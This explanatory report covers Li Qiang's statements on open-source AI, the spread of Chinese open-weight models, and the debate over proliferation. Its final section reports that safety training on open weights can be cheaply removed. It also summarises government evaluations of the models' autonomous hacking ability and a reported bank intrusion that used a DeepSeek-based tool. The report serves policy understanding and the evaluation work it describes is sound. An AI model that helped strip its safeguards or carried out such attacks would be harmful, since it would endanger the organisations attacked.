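# Li Qiang on open-source AI and sharing Chinese models with other countries

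## What has Li Qiang said about open-source AI?

Li Qiang has been premier of China since March 2023. The premier heads the State Council, the central government, whose ministries draft and carry out policy on industry and technology. *Premier says China's tech advancements an 'opportunity' for the world* (Chan, Associated Press, 2026) and *China Premier Warns of AI 'Monopoly' as US Effort Quickens* (Bloomberg, 2025) both rank him second among China's leaders. He is below Xi Jinping, the president and head of the ruling Communist Party, which sets the overall direction of policy. In July 2026 Xi gave the keynote at the World AI Conference (WAIC), the yearly Shanghai event that Li had opened the summer before. DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford collection of specialists' comments, took this as a further sign of the government's focus on AI. Li speaks for government policy with authority, but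 he does not set it alone, and his speeches do not bind ministries or companies as regulations would.

Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A company with a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, so it can monitor what customers do and cut them off. The developer of an open-weight model puts the weights online, where anyone can download, run and modify them, usually without seeing the training data. For a model to be open-source in the strict sense, the developer must also provide enough code, information about the data and legal rights for outsiders to study and rebuild it.

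Officials and journalists rarely use "open source" in its strict sense. The state broadcaster CCTV's explainer *开源共享赋能创新 中国AI智惠世界* (2026) compares a closed model to a restaurant where diners eat well but take nothing home. At an open one, customers may take the food home, change the recipe and sell their own version. In this comparison, the weights are the food, and the technical report and training methods are the recipe. Li uses the term 开源 (open source) but has not said whether he means sharing the weights, the technical report and training methods, or both.

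### Tianjin, June 2025

On 25 June 2025, Li spoke at Summer Davos, the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in China. Most of the speech, *China Premier Li Qiang's address to the Annual Meeting* (2025), was about trade. He turned to technology only near the end, where he mentioned high-speed railways, electric vehicles and AI, and said that Chinese technologies led the world in areas such as green energy and advanced manufacturing. He added, "And most notably, China's innovation is open and open-source." He said China was willing to "share indigenous technologies and innovation scenarios with the world" and to support joint research.

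The passage does not tie the phrase to AI in particular. The speech mentions AI only once, in a clause about its use across industries, and does not mention AI risk. A railway is not open-source in the software sense, so the phrase is best read loosely, as a claim that China does not keep its inventions to itself. The offer attached to it is a statement of willingness and does not specify a recipient, product or date.

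### Shanghai, July 2025

A month later, on 26 July, Li spoke about AI itself at WAIC. The wording of the speech comes from summaries and press reports. The main official account is Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025), a summary that mixes quotation with paraphrase. *Premier Li Qiang* (2025), from the state's international broadcaster CGTN, follows it closely. Other sentences from the speech appear in foreign reports, including Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025), Reuters (2025) and Business Day's *China proposes global framework to govern AI development* (2025), which is also a Reuters text. Some phrases may therefore be closer to Li's own words than others, and even the direct quotations are translations from Chinese.

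| Wording | Where it appears | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| China is willing to "share its AI development experience and technological products", especially with the Global South (the developing and emerging countries) | Xinhua, CGTN | Direct quotation |
| China "will be more open in sharing open-source technology and products" | Xinhua, CGTN | State media's paraphrase |
| China would "actively promote" open-source AI | Dawn | Two quoted words inside a paraphrase |
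| AI could become "the preserve of a few countries and a few enterprises" | Dawn | Direct quotation |
| AI could become an "exclusive game" | Reuters | Two quoted words inside a paraphrase |
| "openness, sharing and fairness in access to intelligence" | Dawn | Direct quotation |
| All countries and companies should have "equal rights to use it" | Business Day | News agency's paraphrase |

The "equal rights" line needs the most care. Business Day printed it without quotation marks, as the agency's summary of what Li wanted. Nine days after the speech, W.Media's *China proposes global AI governance and open source sharing* (2025) put the whole sentence in quotation marks and attributed it to Li. The nearest direct quotation is the one about fairness in access, which is a weaker claim. A right to use AI would oblige someone to provide it, whereas a government can favor fairness without being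 obliged to provide a model to anyone.

"Exclusive game" and "the preserve of a few countries" look like two translations of one Chinese phrase. Sobhan (2025), in *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*, drew on both agencies' reports and printed both versions, so readers could mistake one warning for two. In Dawn's fuller quotation, Li names "technological monopolies, controls and blockage" as the cause. He also complained of a shortage of chips. Three days before he spoke, the Trump administration had published a plan to expand American AI exports to allies. Li did not name a country, but Business Day interpreted his warning as a reference to Washington's attempts to hold China back.

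The evidence for Li's promise to share is Xinhua's English paraphrase, which probably translates a Chinese phrase. *共同推进人工智能发展和治理* (Cui, Shen and Chen, 2025), a People's Daily report written after the conference, says China was willing to tackle technical problems jointly with other countries and to 加大开源开放力度, roughly "step up open source and openness". Xinhua's English has the same two offers in the same order, but the People's Daily report does not attribute the line to Li, so the match is a guess. If it is right, the translator added the words "technology and products", and Li promised more effort on open source without specifying what China would share.

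In the same speech, Li said that however technology changes, it "must remain a tool to be harnessed and controlled by humans", in Xinhua's paraphrase. He also wanted AI to become an international public good, and proposed a global AI cooperation organization. Dawn quotes him as saying that finding a balance between development and security "urgently requires further consensus".

### The documents issued at the conference

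China published two documents in Shanghai that bear on open source, including the foreign ministry's Global AI Governance Action Plan (Chinese text in Huanqiu's *人工智能全球治理行动计划*, 2025). The ministry addressed the plan to "all parties" and listed open cooperation, safety and controllability among its principles. In the article on innovation, it called for a spirit of openness and sharing, international platforms for scientific cooperation, and lower technical barriers. Reuters highlighted a more specific item, an invitation to governments, companies and research institutions to promote exchanges through channels that include a cross-border open-source community.

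That is more concrete than anything about open source in the reports of Li's speech, since a community is at least a place where people could share. But the invitation is to everyone, so it doesn't commit China to any particular part of the work.

The other document is the International Open Source AI Cooperation Initiative. Huanqiu's *共绘全球人工智能发展蓝图* (2025) lists it among five results of the conference and says it expresses China's "good wish" (美好愿望) to gather the wisdom of open-source communities and share it around the world. Another of the five results was more tangible. The Chinese weather service launched an early-warning system called MAZU and, as Cui and colleagues report, donated a version for cities to Djibouti and Mongolia. Such a donation shares a product without requiring anyone to publish model weights.

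A year later, on 17 July 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, and other departments issued an action plan for AI cooperation. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) lists promoting open-source development among the plan's eight areas, along with data and computing power. A 2026 report from Fudan University counts supplying open-source models among the ways China is already carrying out the 2025 Action Plan.

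### Dalian, June 2026

At the next Summer Davos, on 24 June 2026, Li gave AI a much larger place in his account of the Chinese economy. In the official English version of his speech, *Address by H.E. Li Qiang Premier of the State Council* (2026), he reported "explosive growth" in the sector. He also spoke of a "China Opportunity 2.0", in response to some critics abroad who had begun to speak of a "China Shock 2.0", in which Chinese high-tech industry overwhelms others.

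In the Chinese full text of his speech, *李强在第十七届夏季达沃斯论坛开幕式上的致辞（全文）* (2026), Li described access to advanced technology as part of that opportunity. He said that China innovates "with the door open" (开门搞创新) and that many of its innovations take the open-source route, so more countries, especially developing ones, can obtain and afford new technologies. He also said that cumulative worldwide downloads of Chinese open-source AI models had passed 10 billion (100亿). The interpreter gives the same figure in English in a World Economic Forum podcast.

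*坚持开放共赢 驱动创新发展* (Zhang, Zhou and Shao, 2026) repeated the number for Xinhua in July, and Economic Daily's *开放协作托举人工智能普惠发展* (2026) still gave it as "over 10 billion" in November. Neither Li nor the two articles explained who counted the downloads, from what date, or what counted as a download. One developer can download the same model many times, and an automated system can do so thousands of times, so the total is a poor guide to the number of users. Li also didn't say how many of the downloads went to developing countries, although his previous sentence was about them. The figure is good evidence that Chinese models are easy to get and that people download them, but weak evidence about who benefits.

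The whole passage describes what Chinese developers have already done. In Dalian, Li promised that China would take a more active part in international innovation networks and keep working with others on rules for AI, but he didn't mention open source in either promise.

Li spoke more sharply about risk than he had in Tianjin. He said technology was advancing at unprecedented speed and becoming markedly harder to control. He warned of 技术失控 (technology slipping out of control) and said serious consequences were likely if governance failed to keep up. He gave these warnings later in the speech than his praise of open source, and he did not connect the two.

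### Wuzhen, November 2026

The official theme of the 2026 World Internet Conference in Wuzhen included open source. Li's keynote there on 3 November, *在2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会开幕式上的主旨演讲* (2026), mentions it in one short phrase. In the first of four proposals, he said that "we should" put more into innovation, encourage open source and openness (鼓励开源开放), do more joint research and support the wide use of new products. Xi had used the same phrase about open source at WAIC that July.

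In his next sentence, Li pledged that China would keep innovating with the door open, promote technology transfer and knowledge sharing, and build a global digital ecosystem with other countries. Under his third proposal, he also pledged that China would help countries in the Global South build digital infrastructure, train skilled people and improve their technical abilities. Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for people-centered internet development amid AI advances* (2026), the English readout, keeps the pledge on technology transfer but omits the call to encourage open source and does not mention open source anywhere else.

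Li spent far more of the speech on human control. He spoke of a fear that machines would come to manipulate people, and asked how technology could stay under human control. He said that however humanlike AI became, people had to keep the leading role and machines had to remain their trustworthy tools. His second proposal, on security, was that the "safety reins" should tighten as innovation speeds up, and that countries should work together to prevent loss of control and misuse. He also objected to stretching the idea of national security and to building a "digital iron curtain". In other words, he wants countries to cooperate against dangerous uses of AI, but not to impose export controls in the name of safety.

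### What he promised and what he left open

Li's commitment to open source did not grow firmer over the four speeches. He made his strongest commitment in Shanghai, where he said China would be more open in sharing open-source technology. Later, in Wuzhen, he described open source as something everyone should do, and China's own pledge was about something else.

This is easy to overstate, because the "we" that Li said should encourage open source includes China, and the Wuzhen pledge repeats the phrase about the open door, which Li had explained in Dalian by pointing to the open-source route. The firmer wording from Shanghai is also a paraphrase. Still, a foreign government that wanted to hold China to its word on open source would find little to cite beyond Xinhua's sentence about sharing technology and products and Dawn's sentence about promoting open-source AI, in which only the words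 "actively promote" are quoted from Li.

The promises we have in Li's own full sentences concern experience, products, technology transfer, knowledge, infrastructure and training, and the word "weights" does not appear in any of his three full texts. China could keep all of these promises with closed models. A Chinese company could sell a ministry in a developing country cheap access to a model on the company's servers, build the data center and train the staff without ever releasing the weights. The supplier could then change or withdraw the service. If the ministry had downloaded the weights, it could keep running the model after relations soured, provided it had the chips. Li himself has said that chips are scarce and that countries differ widely in computing power.

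He has not named a model either. Nothing in the full texts or the Shanghai reports indicates whether China means to share its newest systems or older ones, under what license, or for how long. He has also not set any safety condition, such as a test a model should pass before release. He demands human control but has not said who would exercise it once thousands of people hold copies of a model. The developer of a closed model can shut off a user's access, but nobody can do that once the user has downloaded the model.

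Others in Wuzhen did discuss open source and risk together. Economic Daily reported that Wang Jian, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering who heads Zhejiang Lab, warned there that open source does not mean having no boundaries, and called balancing sharing with risk control a test for the world's open-source community. Li has not said where he would draw such a boundary, or whether the government or the companies should draw it.

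## How are DeepSeek, Qwen and other Chinese models connected to his offer?

Companies built and released the models that Li praised in Dalian, and the best known of these models came out before his offer. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou startup that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1 on 20 January 2025, six months before Li's speech in Shanghai. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. Its license lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. A week after its release, the chipmaker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in US stock market history. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a brief from Stanford's AI institute HAI and DigiChina, that R1 was not the best model for every purpose but appealed to users because it was free to adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many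 uses.

Qwen spread more gradually. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, introduced the family in 2023 and kept adding models of many sizes, some small enough to run on a phone. In 2024 it restricted some versions of Qwen 2.5 to research, but in April 2025 it released Qwen 3 under a license that allows commercial use. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 open language models and found that Qwen overtook Meta's Llama in total downloads in September 2025. By February 2026, 69% of new derivatives (models made by further training an existing one) were based on Qwen, up from 1% two years earlier.

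Other Chinese companies followed. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's loudest defenders of closed models, but the company went from no releases in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models (Hugging Face, 2026). Meinhardt and colleagues attribute this shift partly to competition, since the availability of good models on generous terms put pressure on rivals to offer the same.

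### How much did the government have to do with it?

On the day DeepSeek released R1, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was at a symposium where Li heard opinions on the draft of the government's annual work report. The state broadcaster CGTN confirms this in *Behind China's rising AI startup DeepSeek* (Zhao, 2025), which includes a picture of Liang speaking there. According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, Liang was the only guest from a language-model company. The others included bankers, a university official and a champion gymnast.

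The meeting is evidence that Li's office had noticed DeepSeek, but not that the government paid for R1 or told the company to release it. DeepSeek had already finished the model by then. Meinhardt and colleagues say the invitation came only after an earlier model, V3, had attracted wide attention, and that DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state support. A year later, the head of MiniMax became only the second guest from an AI company at the premier's symposium, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan*.

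Still, according to the Stanford brief, the state played a "substantial role" in the rise of Chinese open-weight models, though it was not solely responsible. Most of its help was indirect. Beijing has promoted open source since its 2017 AI plan, paid for much of the education and public research that produced the engineers, and supported the construction of computing centers. Some local governments now fund projects that work with open-source communities, and state bodies have a stake in at least one developer, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). By one count, at least 72 local government agencies were also using versions of DeepSeek's models by March 2025.

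The brief's third judgment is that this support may not last. It points to reports that DeepSeek executives faced travel restrictions, and to the crackdown on technology companies that began in late 2020. Li could offer these models to other countries because private companies had already put them online. His government's main power over future releases may be to stop them.

### Why do the companies and the state want this?

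Alibaba has the plainest commercial reason to give its models away. Chinmayi Sharma (2026), a law professor at Fordham University, argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that the company uses Qwen as a "funnel" into its cloud business. A customer who starts with the free model may later rent Alibaba's computers to run it. Sharma says AI revenue from the cloud business helps justify about $17 billion a year of spending on infrastructure. Rai (2026) reports in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that Alibaba already distributes Qwen through its cloud in Southeast Asia and Africa.

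DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud of their own. Meinhardt and colleagues think the two companies are relying on partners to run their models on different providers' machines. US export controls make this more attractive because they limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy. A developer without enough chips to serve everyone can release the weights and let others supply the computing power. That last point is an inference, but it fits what happened to Moonshot, another startup, which had to stop taking new subscribers within days of launching Kimi K3 in July 2026.

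Researchers at these companies also see open release as a way to gain credibility in the global AI community, according to the Stanford brief, and that credibility presumably helps with hiring and fundraising. Fu Qiang of Moonshot told state television that the company chose open release because it wanted people to follow its technical progress and the whole open-source field to advance, according to 央视网, the broadcaster's website.

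Ngor Luong, an analyst at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, sees an industrial strategy behind China's open models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) argues that open weights and low prices speed up adoption abroad, and that wide adoption helps developers improve the models, which brings in more users. Low prices also make it harder for American companies to charge a lot for similar work. The clearest American response so far has been to release more open models. OpenAI released open models in August 2025, its first since GPT-2, and Meta and Nvidia released new ones in the summer of 2026. None of this proves that Beijing set out to undercut American companies.

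Meinhardt and colleagues emphasize the diplomatic benefits for the state. Beijing presents itself as an advocate of fair access to technology, in contrast to American export controls and closed models. They find the phrase "equal rights to develop and use AI" in the foreign ministry's governance documents, which may explain why a news agency attributed very similar wording to Li. They add that wide use of Chinese models on Chinese-run infrastructure would bring China business and perhaps political influence.

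There is little commentary on Li's July 2025 speech itself, and most analysts have written about the wider policy. The China-Global South Project's *China Plans Global AI Coordination Body*, a short news item, noted that he linked open-source sharing to China's willingness to share its development experience with the Global South.

The companies and the state have overlapping but different goals. If an African ministry downloads Qwen and runs it on its own machines, Beijing may gain goodwill while Alibaba earns nothing. Alibaba has already said it wants to charge the heaviest users of its open models, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*.

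### How widely do people use them?

CCTV told viewers in August 2026 that Chinese models had 41% of all downloads of open models worldwide, but left out that the figure covers only one year and one website, Hugging Face. Hugging Face's spring report said that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the past year, the largest share. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the period as February 2025 to February 2026 and the American share as 36.5%.

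Other counts give quite different pictures.

| Who counted | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | China 41% | Downloads on its website over about a year to early 2026 |
| Meinhardt and colleagues | China 17.1%, US 15.8% | Downloads on Hugging Face, August 2024 to August 2025 |
| Lambert and Brand | China 1.15 billion, US 723 million | About 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, November 2023 to March 2026 |
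| Alibaba | Qwen, over 3 billion | All platforms, by the company's own count |
| Hugging Face, as TNW reports | Qwen, 2.045 billion | Its website only, 2026 up to August |
| Li Qiang | Chinese models, over 10 billion | Not stated |

China is ahead in both counts, but its share is 41% in one and 17.1% in the other. The two periods overlap by about half a year, so growth alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Hugging Face also reports that independent developers accounted for 39% of all downloads in 2025. Added to 41% for China and 36.5% for the US, that would come to more than 100%. The 41% therefore probably leaves out independent developers' models or assigns them to the country of the original model, while the Stanford figure of 17.1% seems to keep them in the total as a separate group.

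Even accurate download counts would not measure use. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files, so automated systems can inflate their totals just as they can inflate Li's. The totals can also understate use, because a bank could download a model once, copy it to its own servers and use it for a million customers. They also leave out downloads from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. About three quarters of the downloads are of small models, with under 10 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). When Lambert and Brand compared each model with others of its size, they found exceptional uptake of two large American models, from OpenAI and Nvidia.

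Data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, come closer to measuring use than downloads do. Lambert and Brand report that Chinese models' share of the text that open models processed there rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months. The figure covers only the ten most-used open models each month and leaves out everyone who runs a private copy. But downloads also show Chinese models ahead, which makes their lead among open models hard to dismiss.

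Li's figure of 10 billion is several times larger than Lambert and Brand's total from three months earlier, so it must include more websites or more kinds of model, or use a looser definition. None of these figures measures how much of the use is in developing countries, and Hugging Face observes that models tend to be most popular in the regions where their developers work.

### Sunflower: a Ugandan model built on Qwen

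Sunflower, a family of language models for Uganda, is an example of sharing in practice. People in Uganda speak about 40 languages, and the big AI companies serve few of them well. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit, developed Sunflower with the government and launched it in October 2025. Farmers use a service built on it to get weather updates and crop advice in their own languages.

Akera, Ouma and colleagues (2025) built Sunflower from two Qwen 3 models. They gathered text that was mostly missing from the web, scanning out-of-print books and transcribing more than 500 hours of talk shows from a Ugandan radio station. They then trained the models further on about 750 million characters of this material, which took around eight hours on eight advanced chips for the larger model. Finally, they used shorter rounds of training to make the models follow instructions and to reduce invented answers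 and endless repetition.

Local training more than doubled Qwen's translation score. On a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the output matches a human translation, the larger Sunflower model averaged 0.400 across 31 languages, while plain Qwen 3 of the same size averaged 0.192. Without local training, Google's Gemma 3 scored higher than Qwen, at 0.227, but Qwen did better on another measure. These mixed results don't clearly support Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026), which reports that Ernest Mwebaze, one of the developers, chose Qwen over American models partly because it handled Ugandan languages better. He may have meant that Qwen learned them better, which these scores don't test. He also found it cheaper and easier to customize.

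China's government has no visible role in Sunflower. The Hewlett Foundation and Canada's IDRC paid for the work, and the acknowledgments list Ugandan partners. Alibaba contributed by publishing Qwen 3 under a license that allowed the work. Yet Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026) presented Sunflower alongside Li's Wuzhen speech as an example of what open-source AI can do for developing economies.

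Sunbird has Sunflower's weights and training data and the right to keep using both, so Alibaba cannot switch Sunflower off. Sunbird can also choose between suppliers for the underlying model. In 2026 it released a preview version, *Sunflower Gemma4 E2B*, which is built on a Google model and covers 69 African languages. It has also gone back to Alibaba for *Sunflower-Qwen3.5-9B*, which covers 67. In both cases it depends on a foreign company to train the underlying model, and it still needs chips and money.

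### MAZU: a weather service in the cloud

MAZU, the early-warning system that China gave to Djibouti and Mongolia in 2025, comes much more directly from the state than DeepSeek and Qwen do. Gong (2025) reports in *China's Climate Early Warning AI System* that the Shanghai Meteorological Service developed MAZU's urban version with research institutions, including the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. By August 2026, weather agencies in more than 40 countries had used MAZU through the cloud, and seven countries, including Pakistan and Ethiopia, had customized versions, according to Xinhua's *China's AI models bring innovation, opportunities, not threats* (2026).

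A country with few forecasters and little computing power could benefit greatly. Djibouti's upgraded version of MAZU, which China delivered in July 2026, divides the map into squares 3 kilometers wide instead of 9 and updates its three-day forecast every six hours. It was due to enter service by the end of the year, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai-developed weather early-warning system expands overseas application* (2026), so it is too early to judge how well it works. China plans to support MAZU in 30 countries over five years.

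A weather agency that uses MAZU decides whether to issue a warning and can compare the forecast with its own observations, but it doesn't run the cloud version itself. If the Chinese operator changed the model, had an outage or ended the service, the agency would have to return to whatever it used before. A customized version may fit local conditions better without giving the agency more control over the underlying model.

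China has since launched a box of hardware and software that receives satellite data and produces weather forecasts locally, according to the Shanghai government's *Initiatives boost early weather warnings* (2026). This reduces the need for a distant data center, but the data come from China's Fengyun satellites.

Sunflower fits what Li has said about open source, while MAZU fits his promises of products and help for the Global South. MAZU is the better example of something his government gave, but its users get less control than Sunflower's.

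### Independence or a new supplier?

Chinese state media claim that open models make countries more independent. Xinhua's commentary compares building on one to owning a house instead of renting space in someone else's walled garden. Some African developers made the same comparison, according to 总台环球资讯, a news service of China's state broadcaster, which summarized a New York Times report from August 2026. They also said that Chinese companies offered free computing credit and engineering help, while American companies did little locally. Njaaga reports in *Kenya researchers push African ownership of Chinese AI models* that researchers in Kenya want African governments to build homegrown systems on Chinese open models.

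Low cost is a large part of Chinese models' appeal. The Kenyan entrepreneur Sentai Simons told Xinhua that he spent about $25,000 building a searchable database of legal records with a Chinese model, and that using a commercial service such as Anthropic's Claude would have cost more than $1 million. This is his own estimate, published in a state media article that promotes Chinese AI. Even if it is ten times too high, a small company could depend on the saving to exist.

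Sharma accepts that weights have real value to users, who can copy a model and keep it forever, but she objects that they are one layer of a larger system. Users also need chips, cloud services and trained engineers, which Chinese companies are eager to supply. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that consisted of DeepSeek running on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Sharma compares this with telecoms, where Chinese lenders helped poorer countries buy Huawei and ZTE networks that later proved very hard to replace.

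She thinks countries will depend on suppliers most for future models. A country can keep the weights it has, but they will fall behind, and it will need a supplier for better ones. For now she calls the dependence shallow, because a ministry can still retrain on an American model within months. Sunbird's move between Qwen and Gemma supports her view. Switching would be harder for a government that had bought the model, the cloud and the chips from one company, so how a country gets a model matters at least as much as where the model comes from. American suppliers create dependence too, and Sharma notes that African AI projects rely heavily on American clouds and grants.

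Chinese developers also have to follow content rules, including political censorship, for models they offer in China. Meinhardt and colleagues explain that these rules can shape a model from the choice of training data onward, so a user abroad who downloads the weights may get the restrictions too. They report that investigators found such restrictions fairly easy to remove, and that many business users do not mind them. An insurance company sorting claims may never ask about Tiananmen Square, but a school or news service might, and its staff may not notice what an answer leaves out.

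Sunflower shows that censorship need not come from China. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, asked both models why Ugandan members of parliament earn so much. The answer from Alibaba's Qwen acknowledged that their pay was controversial, while Sunflower's attributed it to their hard work and the need to attract talent. The test doesn't establish whether anyone intended this, but people who can retrain a model can add their own bias as well as remove existing bias.

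## Does sharing model weights spread dangerous capabilities?

Sunbird AI retrained Qwen without needing Alibaba's permission, and a criminal group could do the same. This is why people worry about proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more people, groups or states. The worry applies to open-weight models from any country, but in 2026 it has centered on Chinese ones, which have led the field.

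### Why release is hard to undo

If the developer of a closed model discovers after release that the model is good at something dangerous, it can withdraw the model or limit who may use it. The developer of an open-weight model can stop offering new downloads but cannot take back the weights people have already downloaded.

The developer also cannot monitor or ban people who run the model on their own machines, so the only remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that people with the weights can often reverse this training easily. A 2026 joint report by the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party puts the cost of removing the safeguards from one recent Chinese model at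 a few thousand dollars of computing.

If a model has a dangerous capability, releasing its weights makes that capability permanently available. But whether a particular model is dangerous depends on what it adds to the tools people already have and on how well defenders have prepared.

### The case for release

Supporters of open weights say outsiders can examine a model properly only if they have its weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that many technology companies signed in July, argues that a broad community can find weaknesses and develop safeguards that one company would miss. UK AISI uses open-weight models for some of its safety research.

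American government testers have benefited from open weights. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the US standards institute, downloaded the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 model and ran a full set of tests on its own servers. When CAISI and UK AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before its weights were released, the model's hosting setup limited them to a few tests.

The letter compares open weights to open-source software, which has a long record of outsiders finding and fixing flaws. The comparison holds for a flaw that hurts the user, such as a tendency to obey instructions hidden in an email, because the user wants the fix. It fails when the model helps attackers, who have no reason to install a safer version.

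The other arguments are about control. Users who run their own copy gain some independence from suppliers, as Sunbird did, and can keep their data at home. The letter adds that relying on a handful of closed models would leave critical technology with a few providers, whose failures would affect everyone. Li makes a version of this argument when he warns about AI becoming the preserve of a few countries and companies.

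### How capable are the Chinese models?

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined what was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. One of its hacking tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable version and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 38.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release. Across all its hacking tests, CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

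UK AISI reached a similar estimate with different tests. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks it did only as well as a model nearly seven months older. Open models had trailed by six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports the same weakness in long attacks. The model often got through the early stages but did not solve any of the long scenarios.

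Kimi K3, released in July, scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). UK AISI and CAISI also ran Kimi K3 ten times through "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
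|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7, for the best two |
| Browser flaws exploited far enough to run the attacker's own code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

The one complete attack matters more than the average because the institutes concluded from it that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones, since nobody was defending it, the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had built in a way through. The institutes also called their results preliminary, and K3's overall hacking score is based on ExploitBench alone.

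### How much do safeguards matter?

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that CAISI had written with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten exploit-building tasks without such a purpose. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 also never refused on SaferAI's own hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The wording of the tasks may explain the difference.

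Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. In the comparisons with American models, CAISI and UK AISI measured those models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off to find out the most they could do, but the public gets them with the safeguards on. An open model that is some months behind but complies may therefore be more useful to an attacker than a better closed model that refuses. Refusals can also obstruct a company that wants to test its own defenses, which is one of the better arguments for releasing model weights.

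The evidence on biology is weaker. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but did not check whether the answers were right. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that DeepSeek's R1 scored 38.6% on a test of virology, against a human average of 22.6%. A good score on written questions does not show an ability to make a virus in a laboratory.

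### What does an open model add for an attacker?

None of these tests compares people who have a model with people who don't, which would be the most direct measure of added danger, but price gives a rough idea of it. UK AISI estimates that one long run at the simulated company network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the older Claude models it used as a comparison. The cheap runs usually fail partway, but at those prices an attacker can afford to try many targets.

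In at least one real case, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days, in late September and early October 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. This is good evidence that criminals use these models, but weaker evidence that sharing weights spreads dangerous capabilities, because an attacker could also have reached a DeepSeek model through an online service, and might have managed with another company's model.

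Defenders get some warning, because the most dangerous abilities have so far appeared first in closed models. UK AISI calls the gap before open models catch up a preparation time, when organizations with access to the best closed models can find and fix their own weaknesses. The gap is only four to seven months. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure the risk were slowing preparations.

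UK AISI had cautioned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview made in April, and by September one apparently had. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because of its hacking ability. The House committee then cited an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open model, presumably GLM-5.3, could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. The developer competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in the claim, but NIST also found that Z.ai's model was the best open-weight model at hacking so far.

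Five months after Anthropic withheld a model as too dangerous, anyone could apparently download one of similar skill. For hacking, this makes the argument that open models spread dangerous capabilities considerably stronger than it was a year earlier. In June, a cautious reader could still say that open models lacked the skills that had alarmed governments.

### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release the weights by the 27th. Its performance alarmed Silicon Valley, and some American officials reportedly considered stopping US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The industry letter followed on 24 July. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signers and credited Microsoft with organizing the letter. The signers included Nvidia, Amazon, Google, Meta and, somewhat later, OpenAI.

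The letter's signers ask American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to give startups and researchers more computing power. The letter never mentions China. The signers admit that the original developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they argue that attackers will have advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Many signers would gain from wide use of open models, since Nvidia sells the chips that run them and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the servers.

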